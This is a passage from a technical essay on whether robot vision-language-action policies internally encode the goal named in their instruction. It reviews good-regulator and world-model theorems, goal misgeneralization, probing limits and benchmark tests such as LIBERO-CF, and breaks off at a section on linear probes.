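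There are more than two candidates for the reference. Write c for the soup's true position and let the reference be a blend:

r = λc + (1 − λ) · 40

In training, c was always 40, so r was 40 for every value of λ, and all these controllers had the same loss. With the soup at 52 cm, the controller misses by 12(1 − λ) cm. It succeeds at λ = 1, stops 6 cm short at λ = 0.5, and goes to 40 cm, the training position, at λ = 0.

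A little variation in the training data breaks the tie in favour of the controller that tracks the soup, but only weakly. If the soup's position varied around 40 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the controller with λ = 0 would make a root-mean-square error of half a centimetre in each commanded step, compared with a first step of about 20 cm. How close training came to producing the tracking controller would depend on the amount of data and on how easily the network can learn each rule.

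Two modules can also each hold part of the reference. Suppose the backbone supplies the remembered place, and the decoder closes the gripper on the nearest graspable object once the gripper arrives there. If the nearest object in training was always the soup, the two modules would grasp it successfully without either one carrying "soup" as the target. If a carton of milk were at 40 cm, the robot would pick that up instead. This division is plausible in real policies, given evidence that local visual feedback can refine a reach without redirecting it.

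Pretraining may well favour the right solution. A backbone trained on millions of captioned images already has vectors that link "soup" to pictures of soup, and using them may be easier for the network than memorising positions. This is a reason to be somewhat more optimistic about VLAs than about networks trained from scratch, but it isn't evidence about any particular policy. The policy that put the soup on the floor when Grant and colleagues moved the basket by five centimetres also had a pretrained backbone.

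### The same behaviour with a different code

Even if both modules do carry the right goal, the behaviour doesn't determine how they encode it. Let z be the latent that the backbone sends and D(z, s) the decoder's output, where s is everything else the decoder receives. Choose any invertible matrix M. Change the backbone so that it sends Mz, and change the decoder to

D′(z′, s) = D(M⁻¹z′, s)

The new decoder multiplies what it receives by M⁻¹, recovers z, and produces exactly the same movement as before.

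With cross-attention, the change doesn't even need an extra layer. The decoder computes its keys and values by multiplying the latent by two weight matrices, K and U. If KM⁻¹ replaces K and UM⁻¹ replaces U, every key and value stays the same, so the attention weights do too. (A normalisation step at the interface restricts which matrices work, but plenty remain.)

Suppose the latent is (1, 0) when the goal is soup and (0, 1) when it is milk, and let M swap the two coordinates. A readout that an inspector fitted before the swap will now wrongly output "milk" whenever the robot is fetching soup. The backbone and decoder are still compatible, so the robot still does what the user asked.

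This proves that a goal code need not be readable to a fixed outside reader. A probe trained on one policy may fail on another, and further training can make an old probe wrong without changing the policy's behaviour. But this result doesn't prove that the latent carries no goal, because a linear probe refitted after the latent is transformed by M will be exactly as accurate as the old one was before. The new probe can absorb M⁻¹ just as the decoder did.

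A nonlinear re-encoding can make the goal unreadable to any linear probe. For example, training could replace an easily readable code with the two-number code described earlier, in which only the product of the numbers reveals the goal.

Training may rarely scramble codes in practice. When engineers freeze the backbone during fine-tuning, as in the GR00T N1.7 example, its vectors can't change, so an old readout of them remains valid. There is also some evidence that different policies arrive at similar codes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares MolmoBot with pi-0.5 and MolmoAct2, another open VLA, on recordings from real robots. After rotation and rescaling, the three models' encodings of the gripper's opening, its position and its distance from the grasp matched far better than chance. But the researchers fitted separate probes to each model using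 the same labels for all three, and they point out that this produces part of the agreement. They also didn't compare how the models encode goals.

### When the decoder can ignore the instruction

A decoder can ignore the goal when the goal adds nothing to what the image already reveals about the next action. Conditional mutual information makes this precise. For the action A, the latent Z and the image O, it is

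I(A; Z | O) = E[log p(A | Z, O) / p(A | O)]

The conditional mutual information I(A; Z | O) measures how much the latent Z improves a prediction of the action A when the image O is already known. If it is zero over the training data, then p(A | Z, O) equals p(A | O), and a decoder that uses only the image can match the demonstrations as well as one that uses both. Training then does not reward the decoder for using the latent, although it might still do so.

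In GR00T N1.7 the decoder gets its visual information through the latent, so it can't ignore the latent entirely. But it can ignore whatever part of the latent depends on the written instruction, L, if I(A; L | O) is zero.

The training data limit how large these quantities can be. If each scene appears with only one task, the image determines the task and the instruction adds nothing. If a scene appears with soup in 90% of demonstrations and milk in 10%, the choice of task carries at most 0.47 bits. Ten equally common tasks in one scene, roughly as in LIBERO's Goal suite, raise the limit to 3.3 bits. Even then, the instruction matters most at the start. Once the arm is halfway to the soup, its position in the image reveals the target, and the policy could finish the reach without using the instruction again.

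Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar quantity in *CT-VAM* to argue that robots don't need to keep processing language while they move. They assume a module has already turned the instruction into a compact intent G, and ask how much information the raw words still add about the action, which is I(A; L | G, O). If this is at most ε, they call G ε-control-sufficient. Their theorem is modest because it assumes that replacing the words with G hardly changes the distribution of actions, and derives from this that the words add little information.

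They trained a small policy of 68 million parameters that receives no instruction, only camera images, the robot's state and a number identifying the task. It averaged 82.1% on LIBERO, compared with 76.5% for the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA and 86.0% for pi-0, the predecessor of pi-0.5. On the Object suite, it outperformed both models, reaching 94.6%.

The policy turns each task number into a learned vector. A probe could easily map those vectors to the names of the target objects, because each task has one target. But a label such as "soup" for task 7 would come from the probe, and the vector itself may only select one learned way of moving. The success rate would be the same either way. Li and colleagues don't claim that the vector does more than this. They wanted to test the part of the system that controls movement, and left out the part that would interpret language.

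### Theorems that seem to require an internal model

A critic could object that this argument conflicts with several well-known theorems, which appear to show that good control requires an internal model. If so, we could infer something about what a controller contains from its success.

The most famous result is from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to a given state of the system, so its responses are a function of S. They call this function a model.

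The proof is short. If an optimal regulator gave different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the likelier outcome, so it wouldn't be optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. Conant and Ashby accept that optimal regulators that keep several responses may not be models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

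The theorem doesn't help with goals. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but the entropy criterion they use in the proof doesn't depend on that set. A robot that puts every can on the same spot on the floor has an outcome entropy of zero, so it is an optimal regulator, whatever its user wanted. It isn't clear that the theorem establishes much about the environment either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the function from states to responses can be constant, and they don't regard that as meaningful evidence of a model.

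Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems in discrete time. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of joint states of agent and environment that contains only good states and that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then assign beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with x in that set. They also prove that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings.

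Because the theorem is so general, the beliefs it assigns can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so it is a good regulator, and the theorem assigns it one belief that never changes. The observer also chooses which states count as good. In the soup example, these could be "the gripper ends up at the soup" or "the gripper ends up at 40 cm", and the robot is an equally good regulator under both descriptions on the training scenes.

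Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s. It concerns controllers that must cancel outside disturbances. For instance, if a robot has to hold its gripper steady on a ship, its controller must be able to generate a signal that matches the ship's rocking. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates a more general version. In this version, a controller contains a model of its environment if its states track a simplified form of the environment's states, so that advancing the environment by one step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then advancing the controller.

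The theorem concerns the source of the disturbances and takes the target states as given, as part of the problem the controller has to solve. Its conditions are also strong, since the controller must observe the whole state of the plant (the thing it controls), and the system must reach the target states from any starting point and stay there. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the remaining assumptions hard to motivate.

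### What general agents must have learned

The result of Richens and colleagues is the most relevant to modern policies, because their agents receive a goal as input. They assume a fully observed environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent is deterministic. For every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Under these conditions, its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

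|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11, and at most 0.07 when n = 101.

The method offers the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose its goal is either to raise its left arm and then have at most six of its next ten grasps succeed, or to raise its right arm and then have more than six succeed. Raising its right arm is in effect a bet that more than six will succeed. An outsider can change the number until the agent switches arms, and so estimate the chance that a grasp succeeds without looking inside the network. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely on some goals.

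They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need such a world model. It can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

Two of their assumptions don't hold for most VLAs, which see the world through a few cameras and start each action chunk from random noise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but for agents that act randomly, the failure rate δ must be below one half. This is because an agent in the bet can toss a coin between two exclusive options, do its best with the one it picked, and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing which option was likelier.

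There is a serious case that a sufficiently general robot policy must encode how its environment behaves. But in this procedure, the outsider supplies the goal and recovers a model of the environment. The theorem does not show where the policy encodes the goal, or whether both sides of an interface encode it in the same way. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

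Applying the theorem to a VLA would be circular in any case. The theorem assumes an agent that does well on many different goals in one environment. Such an agent has to act differently when the goal changes, so the premise already includes the goal-following that an inspector wants to establish. A policy that succeeds on ten familiar tasks but drops the soup when the basket moves doesn't meet that premise.

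| Result | Main conditions | What it establishes | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible outcome entropy, simplest such regulator | Responses are a function of the system's state | Plays no part in the entropy criterion |
| Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic system that can stay within the good states | An observer can attribute beliefs about the environment | The observer chooses it |
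| Internal model principle, in Baltieri and colleagues | Fully observed plant, success from any start, further assumptions | The controller models the source of disturbances | Part of the problem's definition |
| Richens and colleagues | Fully observed environment, bounded failure on many multi-step goals | The policy determines the transition probabilities | An input to the agent |
| Cifuentes | Also covers partial observation, and random agents with δ below ½ | The same, with different error bounds | An input to the agent |

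### The Watt governor

A controller can also have a reference without any internal state that represents it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used on steam engines, the standard example of this. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens. Van Gelder argued that the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and that nothing in the device represents the speed or calculates a correction.

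One can dispute part of this, because the angle of the arms varies with the speed and some philosophers would call it a representation of the speed. But the target speed depends on the weight of the balls and the lengths of the rods, which don't change while the engine runs. An inspector who recorded every moving part would therefore find a signal for the current speed but none for the target speed.

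A policy with a remembered place can work the same way. The 40 cm may exist only in the decoder's weights, as a tendency to move right when the gripper appears on the left of the image and to slow down as it nears the usual spot. In that case, probing the activations would reveal the gripper's position and perhaps the direction of its next movement, but not a target, because no activation represents one.

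### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An inspector might try to infer the goal from the robot's behaviour instead of its internals. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by searching for a reward function that an agent's behaviour would maximise in a given environment.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the training scenes, a reward for touching the soup and a reward for reaching 40 cm lead to the same optimal movements. So does any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then no behaviour is better than any other. Richens and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that one can fully determine the reward only from the optimal policy in several environments. Moving the soup creates another environment, where the first two rewards lead to different optimal movements.

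Real policies aren't optimal, which makes it harder to infer a reward function from their behavior. If the gripper stops 6 cm short of the soup, it may have been heading for a point between the old and new positions, or for the soup itself and stopped too early. A reward function also describes the policy as a whole, so even a perfect inference wouldn't show whether the backbone sent the goal to the decoder or the decoder supplied it from its own weights.

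### Agents that competently pursued the wrong goal

The failure in the soup example is known in reinforcement learning as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of it and defined it as a case where an agent keeps its capabilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully but navigate to the wrong place.

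The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past the obstacles to the end of the level without collecting it. The maze network that went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese failed in the same way.

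These agents were small, and their task never changed. A VLA receives an instruction, which should help because the user can specify the target. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues. If that also happens in VLAs, the λ in the soup example might vary with the lighting or the colour of the tablecloth. A policy could then reach for the soup in nine tests and for the soup's old place in the tenth.

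### Beliefs and commands inside MolmoBot

The MolmoBot experiments give unusually direct evidence of a feedback loop inside a VLA. When the researchers wrote a false wrist angle into the action decoder, the wrist turned the other way, as one would expect from a loop that compares an estimated angle with a reference and acts to reduce the difference.

The researchers built the edit from the decoder's encoding of the angle, without using the resulting movement. They trained a small network to map the activations onto a circle, rotated the point on the circle by 20° or 40° in either direction, and added the resulting change to the activations at layer 9. They measured the response to 28 edits in seven scenes.

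The response roughly resembles that of the controller in the soup example, except that one step removes about a third of the error instead of half. In a longer test, the false angle stayed in place for four chunks. A controller of that kind would have turned the wrist by about 80% of the false angle and could never exceed 100%, but MolmoBot turned it by 100% to 130%.

The experiment is good evidence that the policy has a reference angle for the wrist, but it does not show where that angle comes from. The policy might set the angle to suit the object the user named, or use one that was common in training. It would compensate in the same way in either case.

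Edits to the gripper command, by contrast, acted directly, with no compensation. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers searched for a vector that, when added at layer 32, would flip the command between open and closed while the arm's joints held still. But the edits also pointed from the cluster of activations that occurs when the gripper is open to the cluster that occurs when it is closed, or the reverse, which suggests that the search found something the policy uses in ordinary runs. In pi-0.5 and MolmoAct2, a push along a single direction flipped the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts, although it also disturbed the arm commands.

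In the arm-freezing experiment described earlier, a simulated pause during a reach shifted MolmoBot's decoded phase towards grasp. MolmoBot normally receives two frames from each camera, taken eight steps apart. The researchers simulated the pause by giving the policy the current frame twice, without physically stopping the arm. The instruction, the objects and the arm's position were unchanged. The shift apparently came from the lack of motion, which had coincided with the right moment to grasp during training.

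The misleading image shifted the decoded phase in both the backbone and the action decoder. As far as the probes could measure, the two modules agreed, and both misrepresented the task. Agreement between modules is one of the conditions for a goal representation that an outsider can inspect, but it did not prevent this error because the image had affected both modules.

The modules can represent even a simple physical fact differently. MolmoBot's backbone receives only images and text, while its action decoder also receives the raw reading of the wrist joint. In a simulation of one house, the researchers turned the wrist through a complete circle. The images and the backbone's activations returned exactly to what they had been, but the decoder's activations did not, because the joint reading was now 360° higher. So the backbone encodes how the wrist looks, while the decoder encodes how far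 the joint has turned. The real joint stops at about 173° in each direction, so this difference would never cause a failure in normal use.

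## Testing behaviour by changing the instruction or the scene

The first test to run on a policy is to change the instruction or the objects on the table and record where the arm goes. An inspector can do this without access to the network's weights, as long as they can give the robot unusual instructions.

Suppose the training data included a scene with soup at the back left of a table, juice at the back right and milk at the front right. In that scene, the demonstrators always picked up the soup. They picked up milk only in other scenes, where it always stood at the back right.

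Three policies could succeed on all these training tasks. One finds the named object in the image. Another has a scene shortcut, so it does the task paired with that scene in training, regardless of the instruction. A third has the instruction shortcut described earlier, so it goes to where the named object was in training.

### What each change isolates

**Naming another visible object** in the instruction leaves the image unchanged. If the arm's first movement changes, the cause must be the words or the action decoder's starting noise. In a simulator, the inspector can also fix this noise.

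**Moving the named object** leaves the words as they were, and tests whether the policy uses the object's current position.

**Removing the instruction** shows what the policy does from the image alone. A policy that follows every instruction may still do the scene's usual task when it has none, so this test doesn't prove that the policy ignores the instructions it gets.

**Inserting a random noun or sentence** checks the previous test, because an empty instruction is unusual and may disrupt the network. "Pick up the piano" looks like a normal instruction but names an object that isn't on the table.

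**Negating the instruction** keeps the noun and reverses the request. If the arm goes to the soup after "do not pick up the soup", the policy may be reacting to the noun alone. Grant and colleagues included negated prompts in their experiments.

**Changing the instruction midway** tests whether the words still matter once the arm is moving and its position already suggests a target.

| Change | Finds the named object | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
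|---|---|---|---|
| None ("pick up the soup") | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Ask for the milk | Milk, front right | Soup, back left | Juice, back right |
| Move the soup to the front left | Soup, front left | Back left | Back left |
| Remove the instruction | No firm prediction | Soup | No firm prediction |
| Ask for a piano | No firm prediction | Soup | No firm prediction |
| "Do not pick up the soup" | Not the soup | Soup | Soup |
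| Switch from soup to milk midway | Turns to the milk | Continues to the soup | Turns to the juice |

Moving the soup doesn't show which of the two shortcuts a policy uses, because the soup's position in training is also the scene's usual target position. A policy with a scene shortcut might even pass this test if it has learned to track the soup by sight in this scene without using the word "soup". Results from negated instructions are ambiguous too, since a policy that finds objects well but doesn't understand "not" would also go to the soup.

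Asking for the milk distinguishes all three policies only because of the layout. If the milk stood at the back right, as it did in the other scenes, a policy with an instruction shortcut would pick it up and appear to have found it. A good test therefore needs the named object's current position, its position in training, and the position of the scene's usual target to all be different.

### Why the first approach needs its own score

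A policy can fail by picking up the wrong object or by failing to pick up the right one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested pi-0.5 on a real robot arm and recorded both which object it tried to pick up and whether it succeeded. The robot succeeded in one run out of ten when asked for the left of three identical cups, and in two when asked for a tube of Pringles.

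These success rates are almost the same, but the failures in the cup test concerned the goal, while those in the other test mostly concerned grasping. In eight runs of the cup test, the arm went to and picked up the middle cup, the usual target in training. In eight runs of the other test, it went to the Pringles but usually failed to pick them up.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues count any contact between the gripper and the instructed object. This measure is much better than success alone, but the gripper can touch two objects in one run. On one set of tasks, pi-0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of runs and the object from the training task in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of runs.

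Scoring which object the gripper approaches first avoids this overlap. Before the test, the inspector fixes a radius around each object, then records which radius the gripper enters first. If an object is absent, its usual place also needs a radius, because an arm that reaches there has nothing to touch.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new, feasible instructions in LIBERO's scene layouts. Its 50 tasks fall into four suites. Fifteen tasks use spatial language to name objects that were only background in training, ten name different objects, ten require longer sequences with new targets, and fifteen involve objects absent from fine-tuning. The researchers ran each task 50 times with policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO.

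| Policy | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched training task's object | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| pi-0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four policies usually went for the object from the training task. OpenVLA-OFT came close to a pure scene shortcut, completing the training task in more than three quarters of the runs where it had not been told to do so. The other three matched no single column of the prediction table, because the instruction changed their behaviour in only some runs.

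The researchers then removed the training task's object from the scenes of the spatial suite and kept the instructions the same. Averaged across OpenVLA-OFT, pi-0 and pi-0.5, contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. So the policies could often reach the instructed object when the usual one was absent. Some of the rise in contact may be due to chance, though, since the arm had fewer objects to touch.

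Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, runs the policy with the instruction and a second policy without it, then exaggerates the difference between their actions:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength of the instruction's effect. Suppose the policy would move 2 cm left towards the soup without an instruction, and 1 cm left when someone asks for the milk on the right. The instruction shifts the action 1 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves half a centimetre left, and with ω = 3, it moves 1 cm right.

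The simplest version gets a₀ by giving the same policy an empty instruction. It raised pi-0.5's average contact with the instructed object from 30.8% to 40.5%. A version that uses a separate policy fine-tuned without language reached 46.3% and cut the old task's completion rate from 60.9% to 36.2%. It also increased the time to compute an action chunk from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

The method can only amplify an influence the instruction already has. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 4.7% to at most 11.3%, even at ω = 3. On the real robot, pi-0.5 with guidance still went to the middle cup in seven of ten runs when the researchers asked for the left one.

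### How much policies can do without an instruction

When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from the ordinary LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, pi-0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and pi-0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 both fell to about 10%, which is what a policy would score by doing the same task every time.

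Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LIBERO-Plus* and also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs instructions on the Object suite. But they report significant degradation only on the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues found a fairly small drop, from 94.5% to 85.0%. Fang and colleagues' result fits better with the fact that tasks in the Goal suite share a scene.

Training a policy without instructions tests whether the benchmark requires language, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, ran this test on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. The policy that never received an instruction averaged 44.6% success, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. With 50 runs per task, or 1,200 per policy, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage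 points, so the 3.2-point advantage of having instructions is uncertain.

On LIBERO, the policy without instructions scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal. It also fitted two large sets of real-robot demonstrations fairly well, with an action loss of 0.13 compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from those recordings, it succeeded in almost no runs, while the ordinary policy averaged 55.2%. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy needs its instructions in scenes unlike its training data.

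Lian and colleagues attribute the shortcut to data in which the scene almost determines the instruction. Their remedy, also called LangForce, adds 64 learned tokens to the backbone and passes only those tokens' vectors to the action decoder. Each token in the backbone can draw only on earlier ones. During training, one branch places the learned tokens before the instruction, so their vectors contain only visual information. The other places them after the instruction, so their vectors can combine it with visual information. The decoder learns to predict actions from each branch, but the robot uses only the second.

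An additional training term rewards the network when the learned tokens' vectors H make the instruction ℓ easier to predict than the image v alone does:

log p(ℓ | v, H) − log p(ℓ | v)

The method is meant to make the vectors that drive the action carry information about the instruction. But in Lian and colleagues' training formula, H comes from the branch in which the learned tokens precede the instruction. Its vectors depend only on the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction beyond what the image already contains. They can make information already in the image easier to use, but that isn't quite what the method is meant to reward.

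The method improved results, whatever the reason. Average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, where the learned tokens alone accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. On a real robot, the policy placed a block of an unfamiliar colour in 9 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 30 for the baseline. A test like LIBERO-CF would give better evidence than these success rates that the policy follows a changed instruction.

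### Moved objects, missing objects and reworded instructions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the target could be moved before a policy failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi-0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and that of pi-0.5 fell to zero at roughly 0.4. The arm tended to go to the target's original position.

Zhou and colleagues also told policies to pick up salad dressing after changing the scene. When they put alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the place empty, the arm still tried to grasp something there. These results count against the policies finding the named object, but they don't show whether the arm was going to the dressing's usual place or to the scene's usual target, because the two were the same. The arm also made almost the same movement when they replaced the instruction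 with "xxx", which favours the explanation that it relied on the scene. The paper presents these as qualitative examples without rates, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

LIBERO-Plus is a much larger benchmark, with 10,030 tasks that vary the layout, camera, robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects barely affected five of the policies they tested, including pi-0, but moving the target caused large drops in performance. They take this as evidence that policies memorise positions instead of recognising objects.

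A policy that ignores language altogether would lose nothing on the benchmark's language test, which rewords the instruction without changing the target. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were ignoring language because rewording caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes, but the drop was still 25.3 points, so the policies were sensitive to wording. Their better evidence comes from a separate test in which they asked for another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

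Newer systems score higher on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a world-action model, reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% on reworded instructions. The second score is good evidence of robustness to phrasing, but it does not show whether the model would go to the tomato sauce when told to.

### A word that calls up a place

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the instruction shortcut. The robot had to choose between a red object and a blue one, placed one above the other in the scene. The instruction named the target by position or colour. The policies had seen all the objects and places in training, but the researchers recombined the layouts and instructions for the test. For example, when the instruction said "red", the red object was at the bottom in training but at the top in the test. The researchers scored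 which object the robot grasped.

| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T N1.6, the version before N1.7, got every spatial instruction right and almost every colour instruction wrong. A policy that ignored the words and always took the same object would average 50% across the "red" and "blue" instructions. GR00T averaged 5%, so it must have been using the words to choose a place instead of a colour.

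The same rule explains GR00T's perfect spatial score. "Top" and "bottom" name places, so a policy that maps each word to a movement follows them correctly without checking what is there. If the researchers had tested only spatial instructions, GR00T would have appeared to follow language perfectly. It also scores 97.0% on LIBERO, according to the same paper.

Being-H0.5, another recent VLA, mostly moved toward the upper object regardless of the instruction. Pi-0.5 often stopped early. The researchers hypothesize that it stopped because the word "red" prompted a downward movement while the image prompted an upward one, and the two cancelled out.

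All the scores are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs for each instruction. Even with so few runs, a policy that chose at random would get one or none right in only about 2 of every 100,000 sets of 20. Pi-0.5's 65% on "top" is much weaker evidence, because random choice would score at least 65% about 13% of the time.

### How many episodes to run

Let the redirection rate be the share of runs in which the arm first goes to the newly named object. Suppose an inspector wants to distinguish a policy with a rate of 5% from one with 15%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The standard approximation for the number of runs per policy is

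n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.15 and p̄, their average, is 0.10. The two terms in the numerator are about 0.83 and 0.35, so n is about 140 for each policy, or 280 runs in total.

With 50 runs per policy, the chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 15% redirection rate would be a little under 40%. Ten runs, a common number on real robots, are nearly useless for this purpose, because the 5% policy would show no redirection about 60% of the time and the 15% policy about 20% of the time.

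The formula assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If each task has m runs and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 20 runs on each of ten tasks for every LIBERO-PRO score. If ρ were 0.2, those 200 runs would be equivalent to about 42 independent ones. An inspector with a fixed budget should therefore usually add scenes and objects before adding repeats.

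Pairing runs also helps separate real differences from chance. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one run per task, and counts the tasks on which only one of the two succeeded. Under camera changes, one new policy succeeded alone on 71 tasks and its baseline on 9, which is a clear difference. For another pair the counts were 31 and 28, which could easily be chance. An inspector can also pair runs of a single policy by starting both from the same scene and noise and changing only the noun in the instruction.

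The redirection rate needs a baseline too. If the arm goes to the milk in 15% of runs after a request for milk and in 14% after a request for soup, the instruction probably had very little effect on where the arm went.

### Whether changed instructions are unfair

A developer could object that fine-tuning on LIBERO teaches a fixed set of tasks, so it is unfair to expect policies to perform others. A result from the real robot partly supports this objection. When the fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, pi-0.5 never succeeded at the task, but with two demonstrations it succeeded in eight of ten runs.

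Fang and colleagues reply that users adopt VLAs because pretraining is supposed to let the models handle new requests. Developers can't anticipate every task, so a useful robot has to cope with unfamiliar ones. That is a good reason to want the ability, but a low score could still reflect missing motor skills rather than a problem with goals.

The colour test answers the objection better. The policies had already learned the objects, places and movements it required, and GR00T N1.6 still chose the wrong object in 95% of runs. Scoring which object the robot approaches first also removes much of the unfairness, since a robot can move towards the milk even if it cannot grip it. A policy that simply lacked a skill might be expected to hesitate or fumble, but OpenVLA-OFT usually completed the old task.

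The objection is most convincing when the request has no right answer. In the colour-test paper, pi-0.5 was run on a real robot and asked for a lemon that wasn't on the table. The arm grasped another object or empty air, but the paper cautions against treating this as definitive evidence of a reasoning failure, because the request had a false premise. An empty instruction has no right answer either. These tests are useful for finding a policy's default behaviour, but that behaviour should not be counted as disobedience.

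### Lost, unused or overruled

When the user asks for milk and the arm goes to the soup, the backbone may have lost the word, so that no later vector contains it. The action decoder may instead receive the word but not use it, or use it but respond more strongly to the familiar scene.

In a simple model, let m be how strongly the latents encode the milk, w how much weight the decoder gives that code, and b the scene's pull towards the soup. The chance that the arm goes to the milk is

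P(milk) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − wm))

In this model, the goal is lost if m = 0 and unused if w = 0. Behaviour depends only on the product wm, which is zero in both cases, so changing the instruction or the scene cannot distinguish them.

A goal can affect behaviour even when a stronger pull usually overrides it. If b = 4, the arm goes to the milk in 12% of runs when wm = 2, compared with 2% when wm = 0. If the inspector removes the soup and leaves the milk beside an object with no pull of its own, the arm goes to the milk in 88% of runs when wm = 2 and 50% when wm = 0. The higher contact rates after Fang and colleagues removed the usual object fit this pattern. The gains from their guidance method, which required no retraining, fit it too, because the method works by amplifying an effect the instruction already has.

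But if b is very large, no feasible number of runs would reveal the influence of the words, and a policy may lose the goal in one scene and override it in another. The researchers froze GR00T N1.6's backbone during fine-tuning, so whatever its vectors encoded about red and blue objects was still there when the robot reached for the wrong one. The robot's behaviour can't show whether those vectors identified the right object.

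## Reading the goal from the latents with probes

An inspector with access to GR00T N1.6's weights can record the vectors its backbone sent when the arm went to the wrong colour, and fit a probe to test whether they distinguish red from blue. Fitting the probe is easy, but it is harder to choose what it should predict and to rule out uninteresting reasons for its success.

### Fitting and testing a linear probe

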